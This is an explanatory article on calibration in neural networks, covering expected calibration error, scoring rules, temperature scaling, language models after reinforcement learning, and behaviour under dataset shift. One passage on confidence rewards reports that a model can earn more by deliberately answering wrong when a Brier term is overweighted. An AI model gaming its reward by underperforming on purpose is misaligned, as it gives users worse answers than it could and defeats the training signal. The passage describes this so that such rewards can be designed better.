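# Overconfidence and calibration in neural networks: temperature scaling, dataset shift and fooling images

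## What calibration means and how it is measured

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into kinds of animal or scans into benign and malignant. Neural network classifiers learn to do this from labelled examples, and they assign a probability to each class. Calibration is how closely those probabilities match how often the classifier is right. The idea comes from weather forecasting. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on many days, it should rain on about 70% of them.

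Calibration matters when a decision depends on a network's predicted probability. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) gave two examples in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. A self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when its camera network is unsure about an obstruction, and a diagnosis network should pass uncertain cases to a doctor. They also found that modern networks tend to be overconfident, with predicted probabilities higher than their accuracy.

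### From raw scores to confidence

Suppose a network labels a photograph "dog" with a probability of 80%. Whether that 80% is accurate depends on how often the network is right across many photographs with the same probability, because a single photograph either shows a dog or doesn't.

The probability comes out of two steps. The network first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one. For logits z₁, z₂ and so on, it gives

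probability of class k = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The softmax function turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 for dog, cat and fox into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts the class with the highest probability, and its confidence is that probability, 0.67. Doubling all three logits would raise the confidence to 0.87 without changing the prediction. Confidence can therefore change while accuracy stays the same, so the softmax formula does not guarantee that the two match.

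Perfect calibration is the condition that ties them:

P(prediction correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

If a network is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 should be correct. The probability of being correct is defined over the joint distribution of inputs and labels, so a network is calibrated only with respect to a particular distribution.

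This definition covers only the class the network predicts. A stricter definition requires the probabilities for every class to be calibrated, and *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) explains why someone might want that. If a diagnosis system gives 50% to a benign tumour, 10% to an aggressive cancer and 40% to a long list of other conditions, the doctor needs the 10% to be right too. Most work on neural networks still uses the weaker definition because it is easier to check.

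### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Softmax outputs vary continuously, so too few predictions have a confidence of exactly 0.8, for example, to measure accuracy at that value. Researchers usually divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins, often 10 or 15 of equal width, and compare the mean confidence in each bin with the share of its predictions that are correct. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for each bin. If a network is perfectly calibrated, every bar reaches the diagonal. Bars below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and bars above it indicate underconfidence. Guo and colleagues note that these diagrams do not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap may involve only a few inputs.

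Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number by weighting each bin's gap by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the total. Take 100 predictions that fall into three bins:

| Mean confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
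| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.09. The maximum calibration error, which is the largest single gap, is 0.15. Guo and colleagues suggest monitoring it in high-risk uses. Overall, the network is right 72% of the time, with a mean confidence of 81%.

The nine-point gap between those two percentages equals the ECE only because no bin is underconfident. If the network had got 14 of the last 20 right, its accuracy would have been 75%, six points below its mean confidence, but the ECE would have risen to 0.12. ECE counts both overconfident and underconfident gaps without distinguishing them. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the error into an overconfident part and an underconfident part, which are 0.09 and 0.03 in the altered example.

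### Calibrated but uninformative

A poor classifier can still have a low ECE. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 0.5 for every image in a set that is half dogs and half cats. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its output doesn't help distinguish the dogs from the cats. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) gives a similar example from weather forecasting. A forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated, but the forecast can't help anyone choose a day for a picnic. Both sets of predictions lack sharpness, also known as refinement, which means that the probabilities differ from case to case in line with the outcomes.

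A network can be accurate but poorly calibrated. For example, one that is right 99% of the time but assigns every prediction a confidence of 0.8 is badly underconfident.

Two common scores measure calibration and sharpness together, and lower is better for both. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class, and it is the usual training loss for networks. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, with 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. The constant dog-and-cat model has an ECE of zero, a Brier score of 0.25 and an NLL of 0.69. A second model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 on half the images, of which 90% are dogs, and 0.1 on the other half, of which 10% are dogs. Its ECE is also zero, but because its predictions are sharper, its Brier score is 0.09 and its NLL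 is 0.33.

NLL and the Brier score are proper scoring rules. A rule is proper, in the definition of Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the distribution from which the outcome is in fact drawn, and strictly proper if any other forecast does worse. For the Brier score with two outcomes this takes one line of algebra. If an event has true probability q and the forecast is p, the expected penalty is

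q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term does not depend on the forecast, and the first vanishes only at p = q.

Averaged over many forecasts, the Brier score equals uncertainty − resolution + reliability. Uncertainty is how unpredictable the labels are without the inputs, resolution is how far the outcome frequencies for different forecasts differ from the overall base rate, and reliability is the calibration error. For the sharper dog-and-cat model, these are 0.25, 0.16 and 0. Proper scores have not replaced ECE because they do not isolate calibration. A network can improve its Brier score by becoming more accurate while its calibration stays the same or worsens.

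Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) warn in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that NLL can overemphasise very small probabilities, whereas the Brier score is barely sensitive to them. If the predicted probability of the true class falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the NLL for that prediction doubles from 4.6 to 9.2, but its two-class Brier penalty rises only from 0.98 to just under 1.

ECE is not a proper scoring rule. With unlimited data, always forecasting the base rate gives an ECE of zero, the same as forecasting the true probabilities. On a finite test set, the true probabilities can score worse. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which people's true probabilities of an event are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. If a predictor reports each person's exact probability, all its forecasts differ, so without binning each forms a group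 of one. The observed frequency in each group is then 0 or 1, which differs from the forecast by at least 1/3. A predictor that answers 0.5 for everyone has an error that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows.

Binning reduces this problem but does not remove it. Hartline and colleagues prove that replacing every forecast with the average forecast never increases the measured error, for binned ECE and for the other calibration measures then known. In the altered example above, assigning 0.81 to all 100 predictions would cut the ECE from 0.12 to 0.06, though the predictions would no longer distinguish sure cases from unsure ones. Hartline and colleagues also construct a proper calibration measure, which splits the probability range in two, squares the summed errors on each side, and averages the result over all possible split points.

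### Two errors in the estimate

An ECE computed from a test set is an estimate of the network's true calibration error, and it can miss in either direction.

Binning lowers the measured calibration error because errors within a bin cancel. Suppose a bin holds equal numbers of predictions at 0.92 that are always right and predictions at 0.98 that are right 90% of the time. Every prediction is off by 0.08, yet the bin's mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so it adds nothing to the ECE. Kumar and colleagues proved that the binned error never exceeds the true error and, in contrived cases, can understate it by nearly 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also measured the effect on 25,000 held-out images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using a recalibrated network with 64.3% accuracy. With 15 bins, the calibration error appeared to be about 0.02, but finer bins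 showed that it was at least twice that.

Small samples inflate the estimated ECE. If a perfectly calibrated network makes five predictions at 0.8 confidence, exactly four will be correct only 41% of the time, and the expected gap between accuracy and confidence is 0.13 by chance alone. With 500 predictions, the expected gap falls to about 0.014. ECE uses the absolute value of each bin's gap, so a bin with too many correct predictions does not cancel out one with too few. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences followed those of a real image network, drew 200 predictions at a time, and sorted them into 15 bins. Over a million repetitions, the measured ECE was systematically large, although the true error was zero.

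Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, give the size of this bias for a squared version of ECE. With K bins and n predictions, it is about K/(6n) for a calibrated two-class model whose probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For 15 bins and 200 predictions, the bias is 0.0125, and its square root is equivalent to a calibration gap of 0.11. With the same bins and 10,000 predictions, the equivalent gap is 0.016.

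More bins therefore reduce one error and increase the other, and the best number grows with the size of the test set. Roelofs and colleagues found that bins holding equal numbers of predictions were less biased than bins of equal width. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) found that equal-count bins also made rankings of models depend less on the number of bins. Newer estimators do better still. Berta and colleagues built test cases with a known calibration error and found that most estimators fitted to the same predictions they evaluate overestimated it in 69 to 98% of trials on two-class problems. Their method fits a correction on one part of the data and measures the improvement on another. It overestimated the error in 13 to 34% of trials and tends to err on the low side.

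Chatterjee and Barber restate a theorem that any estimator, however large the test set, can miss the true squared calibration error by as much as an eighth on some distribution, provided the model's outputs cover a range around 0.5. This happens when accuracy jumps wildly between neighbouring confidence values. Chatterjee and Barber consider it a mild assumption that ordinary classifiers do not behave this way, and under that assumption the estimates become usable.

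The choice of bins can change a study's conclusion. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) corrected the average confidence of each network in a family of image networks with different sizes and training histories, then plotted ECE against classification error on ImageNet. The points fell close to a straight line, but whether it sloped up or down depended on the number of bins. The same networks could therefore support the claim that more accurate models are better calibrated or that they are worse calibrated.

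This happens because the upward bias in ECE depends on accuracy. Chance variation in a bin is proportional to a(1 − a), where a is the bin's accuracy, which gives 0.24 at 60% accuracy but 0.09 at 90%. Adding bins therefore inflates the ECE of weak networks more than that of strong ones and changes the slope of the line. Minderer and colleagues advise reading ECE alongside accuracy and checking the result against NLL and the Brier score. Comparisons of ECE are suspect when the networks differ greatly in accuracy or when the test set has only a few hundred examples.

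### Calibrated on which inputs?

Even a perfect estimate of calibration applies only to the kind of inputs it was measured on. A forecaster who always gives a 30% chance of rain is calibrated in a town where it rains on 30% of days, but the same forecaster is off by 0.3 in a town where it rains on 60%. Similarly, a network's predictions at 0.8 confidence might be right 90% of the time on daytime photographs and 70% of the time on night photographs. Those predictions are calibrated on an even mixture of the two but overconfident on night photographs alone.

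Calibration tests differ in where their inputs come from. Most reported ECE values are measured on in-distribution data, which come from the same source as the training data. Under dataset shift, the inputs change but still belong to one of the known classes. Ovadia and colleagues, for example, rotated handwritten digits and blurred photographs. A rotated 4 is still a 4, so accuracy, ECE, NLL and the Brier score can still be computed. Accuracy usually falls under shift, and a network stays calibrated only if its confidence falls by the same amount.

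An out-of-distribution (OOD) input belongs to none of the classes the network knows, though some researchers, including Ovadia and colleagues, also use the term for shifted data. To test inputs from unknown classes, Ovadia and colleagues showed images from a different dataset, Not-MNIST, to a network trained on handwritten digits, and pictures of house numbers to one trained on animals and vehicles. The softmax must still divide a total probability of one among the known classes. Because none of those classes is correct, accuracy and ECE are meaningless. Researchers instead look at the confidence itself or at the entropy of the probabilities, which is highest when all classes are equally probable.

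## Why trained networks become overconfident and how temperature scaling corrects them

Overconfidence occurs even on in-distribution data. Guo and colleagues trained an old and a newer image classifier on CIFAR-100, which contains small colour photographs in 100 classes. LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, had an ECE of 4.85%, while a 110-layer ResNet, a design from the mid-2010s, had an ECE of 16.53%. The ResNet was more accurate, with an error rate of 27.8% against LeNet's 44.9%, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, which has similar photographs in only ten classes, the ECEs were much closer, at 3.02% for LeNet and 4.6% for the ResNet. Most of the other image and text classifiers in the study had an ECE between 4% and 10%.

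### Four changes that came with overconfidence

To find out what had changed since LeNet, Guo and colleagues varied one design choice at a time. They first added layers to ResNets with 64 filters (pattern detectors) per layer, then added filters to ResNets with 14 layers. ECE grew substantially in both experiments.

They also tested batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network to make training easier. Adding it to a six-layer network improved accuracy slightly and made calibration worse, whatever learning rate they used. The last factor was weight decay, a penalty on large weights that developers had come to use less. In a 110-layer ResNet, calibration kept improving as the penalty increased, well past the point where accuracy was best. A developer who tunes weight decay for accuracy alone will therefore tend to set it too low for good calibration.

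Guo and colleagues write that they "cannot claim causality". Changing one setting at a time gives stronger evidence than comparing LeNet with a ResNet, but each change also affects how closely the network fits its training data, so the experiments can't separate the effect of the setting from the effect of the fit. Size alone can't be the cause, since some much larger image models built later are well calibrated.

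### How training inflates the logits

The usual training loss, NLL, may contribute to overconfidence. In a network with two classes, let g be the logit of the true class minus the logit of the other class. The NLL for that example is ln(1 + e⁻ᵍ). The prediction is correct whenever g is positive, but the loss keeps shrinking as g grows, from 0.13 at g = 2 to 0.02 at g = 4, and never reaches zero.

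Multiplying all the logits by a number above one makes every positive g larger. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can therefore keep lowering the loss by enlarging the logits, even if no prediction changes. Bigger networks can fit the whole training set more easily. Weight decay should limit this growth, because large logits generally need large weights.

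Large logit differences become a problem on new data, where some predictions are wrong. For a wrong prediction, the loss is 2.13 at g = −2 and 4.02 at g = −4. Suppose a network's two logits differ by 3 on every input, which gives a confidence of 95%, and the network is right on all its training examples but on only 80% of new ones. Its NLL is 0.05 on the training data and 0.65 on the new data. If the logits differed by only 1.39, the confidence would be 80%. The training NLL would rise to 0.22, but the NLL on new data would fall to 0.50.

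Guo and colleagues saw this divergence in a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. After 250 passes through the training data, they cut the learning rate tenfold, and both test error and test NLL immediately dropped. For the rest of training, test NLL got worse while test error improved from 29% to 27%. They concluded that the network was gaining accuracy at the expense of the quality of its probabilities. Anyone who uses error rate to choose which version of such a network to keep will choose a poorly calibrated one.

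However, overconfidence doesn't require a network large enough to memorise its training data. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2023) cites proofs, the first by Bai and colleagues in 2021, that even simple regression models with fewer parameters than training examples can be overconfident.

Adding parameters doesn't always make calibration worse. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*, analysed a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed. They generated the labels from a known formula, so they could compare the network's confidence with the true probability. With the weight penalty tuned for the best performance, calibration error rose to a peak as parameters were added and then fell, a pattern resembling double descent. There is good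 evidence that logits inflate late in training, but the theory doesn't yet predict which networks this will affect most.

### Dividing the logits by one number

If the logits are too large, dividing them by a constant should help. Temperature scaling does this with a single positive number, the temperature T:

probability of class k = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, higher temperatures move them towards equality, and lower ones push the confidence towards 1. With logits of 4, 2 and 0, the confidence is 0.87 at T = 1 and 0.67 at T = 2. Dividing the logits by a positive number keeps them in the same order, so the predicted class and the accuracy don't change. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) note in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that the logits aren't needed, because raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one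 gives the same probabilities.

To choose T, a developer leaves the trained network as it is, runs it on held-out labelled examples, and finds the temperature with the lowest NLL. For the network above, whose logits always differ by 3 and which is right 80% of the time, the NLL is

0.8 × ln(1 + e^(−3/T)) + 0.2 × ln(1 + e^(3/T))

The slope of this expression with respect to 3/T is the new confidence minus 0.8. The expression is therefore smallest when the new confidence equals the accuracy, 0.8. This happens when 3/T = ln 4, so T = 3/ln 4, or about 2.16. At this temperature, the stated confidence falls from 95% to 80%.

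A single temperature can't correct every error, because real networks are more overconfident on some predictions than on others. Suppose the same network also made predictions with a logit difference of 1, which gives 73% confidence, and was right on 73% of them. A temperature of 2.16 would lower their confidence to 61% and make them underconfident.

Clarté and colleagues (2023) fitted temperatures to eight image networks and got values from 1.07 to 2.14, so every network had been overconfident. The highest was for VGG19 on CIFAR-100, where scaling reduced the ECE from 19.9% to 5.3%. They also tried a simpler rule, which picks the temperature at which average confidence equals accuracy on the held-out data. The two methods gave nearly the same temperatures and calibration errors, although the simpler rule did significantly better on artificial problems that Clarté and colleagues constructed.

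### Why the fit is easy, and when it fails

Mattei and Loureiro show that the negative log-likelihood on held-out data is a convex function of 1/T. Its second derivative is the average variance of the logits under the scaled probabilities, and a variance can't be negative. A search for the best temperature therefore can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one. Guo and colleagues found the best temperature in about ten steps and a fraction of a second.

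Fitting the temperature fails if the held-out set contains no errors, because every reduction in T then lowers the NLL. The fit pushes T toward zero and every prediction's confidence toward 100%. Training inflates confidence in the same way, which is why fitting the temperature on the training set is a bad idea. A small held-out set can contain no errors by chance. A network that is right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of making no mistakes on 20 examples. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 or adding a little smoothing to the fit.

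Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of temperature scaling for calibration, but Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to the statistician David Cox in 1958. Cox tested two-class forecasts using a multiplier equivalent to 1/T. A multiplier of 1 was consistent with good calibration, and one between 0 and 1 meant that the probabilities "vary too much", or are overconfident. Medical researchers still use versions of this test.

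### Comparison with more flexible corrections

Guo and colleagues compared temperature scaling with several other post-hoc recalibration methods. Histogram binning replaces each probability with the frequency observed in its bin. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset. Matrix scaling lets every new logit depend on all the old ones. For 100 classes, this requires about 10,000 parameters, which Guo and colleagues fitted on 5,000 images.

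| ECE (%) | Before | Temperature | Histogram | Isotonic | Vector | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 16.53 | 1.26 | 2.66 | 4.99 | 1.32 | 25.49 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 4.60 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Cars, ResNet-50 | 4.30 | 2.35 | 1.74 | 4.29 | 2.37 | 10.50 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 5.48 | 1.86 | 4.36 | 4.77 | 2.23 | did not converge |

Matrix scaling overfitted badly on CIFAR-100 and left the network worse calibrated than before. Vector scaling performed about as well as temperature scaling because it learned almost identical multipliers for every class.

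Temperature scaling had the lowest ECE in 10 of Guo and colleagues' 15 vision tests, so their results don't fully support their statement that it outperforms all the other methods on vision tasks. The five exceptions were Cars, one CIFAR-10 network, two CIFAR-100 networks and a dataset of house numbers. Temperature scaling wasn't the best on any of the four text tests, though it was usually close.

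Most of these differences are minor. Where temperature scaling had a higher ECE on vision datasets other than Cars, the gap was under 0.3 percentage points, which is small given the errors in ECE estimates. Histogram binning can also change the predicted class, and on ImageNet it raised the ResNet's error rate from 22% to 48%. Temperature scaling had a lower NLL than histogram binning and isotonic regression in all 19 tests, including those where its ECE was higher. The NLL comparison somewhat favours temperature scaling, which is fitted by minimising NLL, but the scores come from test data that wasn't used in the fit.

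Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear method that never changes a network's predicted class. Any linear transformation of the logits that preserves the top class for every input must multiply all the logits by the same positive number and then add the same amount to each. The softmax cancels the added amount, so only the multiplication matters. A more flexible method must risk changing some predictions or be nonlinear, for example by using a second network to choose a temperature for each input. Matrix scaling can still be competitive if its parameters are carefully restrained. It remains unexplained why a single temperature works so well, given that the ideal correction is usually nonlinear even in very simple cases.

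These tests all treat one label per example as correct, although people often disagree about the right one. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, fitted temperatures in the usual way and then scored the models against the full range of human answers. For photographs, fitting the temperature to the human answers instead improved the Brier score by 0.002 to 0.003. For judging whether one sentence follows from another, where people disagree more, it improved the score by 0.045 to 0.134, and the temperature was two to three and a half times higher than the usual one. The two fits used different examples and different losses, so disagreement may not explain the whole difference.

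### Language models before and after reinforcement learning

A language model is also a classifier, because at each step it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first pretrain it on a large body of text by minimizing NLL, then adjust it with further training, often reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a reward more likely.

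Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested whether models are calibrated on whole answers. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers are "Paris" in some wording, the confidence is 70%. They ran more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics, with models from half a billion to about 70 billion parameters. Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and the small ones were as well calibrated as the large ones.

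If a model gives 70% to answers that are right 60% of the time, shifting some probability away from those answers would lower its training loss, the NLL. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no such adjustment of its confidence can reduce the loss. They argue, with experiments but no complete proof, that pretraining finds these adjustments when they are easy to learn. Their explanation also accounts for the contrast with image classifiers, because developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop before it rises, whereas developers of image classifiers often continue as long as the error rate falls.

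Reinforcement learning removes this pressure. *RL-ARC* (2026) describes the standard reward for training models to reason as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose one answer has a 70% chance of being right and the only alternative has 30%. A model gets the highest average reward by always giving the first answer, so its confidence climbs to 100% while its accuracy stays at 70%. Many of the post-trained models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were miscalibrated, usually by overconfidence. They also compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The pretrained version and one trained further on example answers were better calibrated than one that also went through direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the preferred answer in each pair and doesn't use a proper scoring rule.

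Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, instead made pretrained models underconfident on mathematics problems. On school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the 50 sampled answers. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a model which must work out its answer can't predict beforehand how its answers will be distributed, so pretraining can't easily correct its confidence.

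Temperature scaling can recalibrate language models too, but the temperature setting that users adjust acts on each token separately, and its effect on whole texts is less predictable. In a two-token example from Mattei and Loureiro, the first token is nearly a coin flip. The slightly likelier option leads to another near coin flip, while the other leads to an almost certain second token. Lowering the temperature from 0.5 to 0.1 favours the likelier first token, so the entropy of the whole text rises slightly.

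### Training models to report their confidence

Several groups have tried to repair calibration during reinforcement learning itself. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found that the training updates that raise accuracy conflict with those that reduce calibration error. On mathematics and programming tasks, their method, which separates the two goals, matched a standard algorithm's accuracy and substantially reduced overconfidence.

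Others have the model state its confidence in words and add a Brier score to the reward. If that score is weighted too heavily, a model can earn more by answering wrong on purpose. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer, minus twice the squared error of the stated confidence. On a question that a model has a 30% chance of getting right, trying to answer and stating 30% confidence earns −0.12 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports this kind of failure in practice, with poorly designed rewards causing models to lose accuracy mainly on the harder questions.

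Models also tend to state the same few high confidence values from the start, so reinforcement learning rarely samples lower ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that spreading out the stated values in a preliminary round of training improved calibration across 16 benchmarks.

### Stated confidence in recent models

Calibration measurements of commercial models mostly rely on stated confidence, because outsiders often can't see the token probabilities. The results depend heavily on the questions. On Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 very hard questions, models scored between 3% and 25% in August 2025, with calibration errors from 34% to 89%. The organisers had kept only questions that several leading models had failed to answer correctly, which makes overconfidence more likely.

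*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 less extreme multiple-choice questions and found a wide spread in their Brier scores. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, close to a single human volunteer's 0.105. Claude was underconfident on all four types of question. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Because these are Brier scores, the ranking reflects accuracy as well as calibration.

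Filling gaps in mathematical proofs was harder. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), the best-calibrated models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, with an ECE of 0.12 or 0.13. At the highest confidence level, the gap between confidence and accuracy was under 0.01 for GPT-5.2 but 0.12 for Gemini. Claude got only 41% of the answers right despite its good calibration.

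Newer models can still be overconfident or underconfident. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested several of them on reading charts, with 102 scored answers per model. GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence averaged 98%, and 97% of its answers were correct. Claude Fable 5 was equally accurate, but its stated confidence averaged only 89%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's averaged 98%, but 84% of its answers were correct.

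## What happens to calibration when the data change

A developer fits the temperature once, so it stays the same if the inputs later change and accuracy falls. The two-class network from the previous section has logits that always differ by 3 and is right 80% of the time, so a temperature of 2.16 sets its confidence to 80% on every input. Suppose its camera then goes out of focus, and the blur cuts accuracy to 60% but the logits still differ by 3. The confidence is still 80%, so the network is overconfident by 20 percentage points. A temperature of 7.4 would lower the confidence to 60%, but finding it takes labelled blurred images.

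Real shifts usually change the logits as well, and blurring images can make a network less confident. But fitting a temperature on unshifted data doesn't ensure that confidence falls as much as accuracy does.

### Seven methods on altered data

Ovadia and colleagues compared seven ways of producing probabilities. The first two were a plain network and the same network with temperature scaling. The third was a deep ensemble, which averages the probabilities of ten networks trained from different random starts. The fourth, dropout, switches off random parts of one network and averages its predictions over many runs. The fifth, stochastic variational inference, learns a range of plausible values for each weight and averages predictions over weights drawn from those ranges. The last two apply dropout or variational inference only to the final layer, which takes less computation.

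Ovadia and colleagues trained all the models on unaltered data. For the tests, they rotated and shifted the handwritten digits of MNIST. They applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and fog, at five strengths to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs, which gave 80 altered versions of each test set. In Criteo, a set of 37 million records for predicting clicks on online adverts, they replaced a growing share of the categorical entries with random ones.

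| Median ECE on altered data | Plain | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
| ImageNet | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| Criteo | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.085 | 0.100 |

On photographs, temperature scaling improved calibration, but ensembles and dropout improved it more. The median errors understate the problem because they include results on mild corruptions. On the worst quarter of the CIFAR-10 corruptions, the expected calibration error (ECE) was at least 0.288 for the plain network, 0.180 after temperature scaling and 0.110 for the ensemble.

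On the Criteo advertising data, temperature scaling made the median ECE worse. The ensemble also had a slightly worse median ECE than the plain network, but its median Brier score was better (0.366 against 0.385). Ovadia and colleagues concluded that ensembles did best on most measures, which their photograph results support more clearly than their advertising results do.

The ranking was different on the MNIST digits. Variational inference had the lowest accuracy on unaltered digits but by far the best Brier score on heavily altered ones. But it was hard to train on larger problems and did poorly on Criteo, so success on MNIST is weak evidence that a method will work elsewhere.

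When Ovadia and colleagues tested classifiers on classes absent from training, most methods gave high confidence to Not-MNIST images. On images of house numbers, temperature scaling produced the highest entropy. However, a temperature above 1 raises the entropy of every prediction, including those on familiar images, so high entropy alone doesn't show that scaling separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones. Ovadia and colleagues also trained classifiers on news text about ten topics and tested them on ten others. Only the ensemble had consistently higher entropy on the new topics, and temperature scaling barely raised it.

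Even the ensemble did badly on DNA sequences from a mixture of 10 known and 60 unknown classes of bacteria. Fewer than 65% of its predictions with confidence of 0.9 or more were correct.

### Why averaging helps, and where it doesn't

Networks trained from different random starts tend to disagree more on shifted images than on familiar ones, and averaging their predictions lowers confidence when they disagree. For example, if one network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for a blurred photograph of a dog and another gives it 0.3, the average is 0.6. The two networks' Brier penalties are 0.01 and 0.49, with a mean of 0.25, but the penalty for the averaged probability is 0.16.

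The difference of 0.09 is the variance of the two predictions. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) shows that this equality always holds for the Brier score. An ensemble's Brier score therefore can't be worse than the average of its members' scores, and the same is true of NLL.

Ensembling does not guarantee better calibration. An ensemble's confidence can't exceed the average confidence of its members, and it is lower whenever they favour different classes. Its accuracy is usually higher than theirs. Both effects help if the members are overconfident, but an ensemble of well-calibrated networks will tend to be underconfident. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) reports that, under realistic shifts, ensembles were almost always less overconfident than single models but not necessarily better calibrated. For text classifiers built on transformers,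 the design behind most language models, they were almost never better calibrated.

Abe and colleagues also doubt that disagreement gives ensembles a special advantage under shift. They grouped images by how uncertain the individual networks were about them. Within each group, the networks disagreed about as much on familiar images as on shifted ones. The extra disagreement on shifted data therefore came from each network being less certain there. An ensemble's accuracy and calibration error under shift were also close to those expected of a single network that performed equally well on familiar data. In one comparison, an ensemble of four small ResNets had nearly the same Brier score as one wider network.

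Ovadia and colleagues had tested whether a larger network would do as well as an ensemble. They doubled the number of filters in their CIFAR-10 networks, which improved neither accuracy nor calibration under medium and strong corruption. This result is compatible with Abe and colleagues' claim if the doubled networks still performed worse than the ensemble on familiar data, because the claim concerns models that perform equally well there. On that reading, ensembles are a dependable way to get a better model but offer no unique protection against shift. An ensemble of ten networks also needs ten times the computation and storage of one, although Ovadia and colleagues got most of the benefit from five.

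Corrupted photographs are an artificial test. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) used eight tasks with real changes. These included a new mammography scanner, a different staining procedure for tissue samples and wildlife cameras in new places. They trained 420 networks and averaged their predictions in groups of three. Under shift, these ensembles were better calibrated than single networks with every recalibration method tested.

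Scaling each network before averaging gave a lower ECE on shifted data, while scaling the average gave a lower ECE on familiar data in five of the eight tasks. This is probably because the average of calibrated networks is underconfident. Scaling the average removes this underconfidence, which would otherwise offset some of the drop in accuracy when the data change.

For single networks, Roschewitz and colleagues got the best calibration under shift by adding pictures of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the data used to fit the temperature. About one texture picture for every ten ordinary examples worked well. Adding the textures often worsened calibration on familiar data, and for ensembles it often worsened calibration under shift too.

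### Networks that lose calibration more slowly

The network also affects how calibration changes under shift. Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image models from 16 families on ImageNet, on corrupted copies of it and on several sets of new images, including artworks and photographs chosen because a ResNet had misclassified them. Two newer families, Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, were among the best calibrated. Neither relies on convolutions, the small sliding filters that ResNets use to detect local patterns. Their calibration also worsened as the images became more corrupted, but more slowly than that of the other families.

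Within most model families, the larger models had a slightly higher ECE on clean images but a lower one under strong corruption. So Guo and colleagues' finding that larger networks are worse calibrated doesn't hold for these models under shift.

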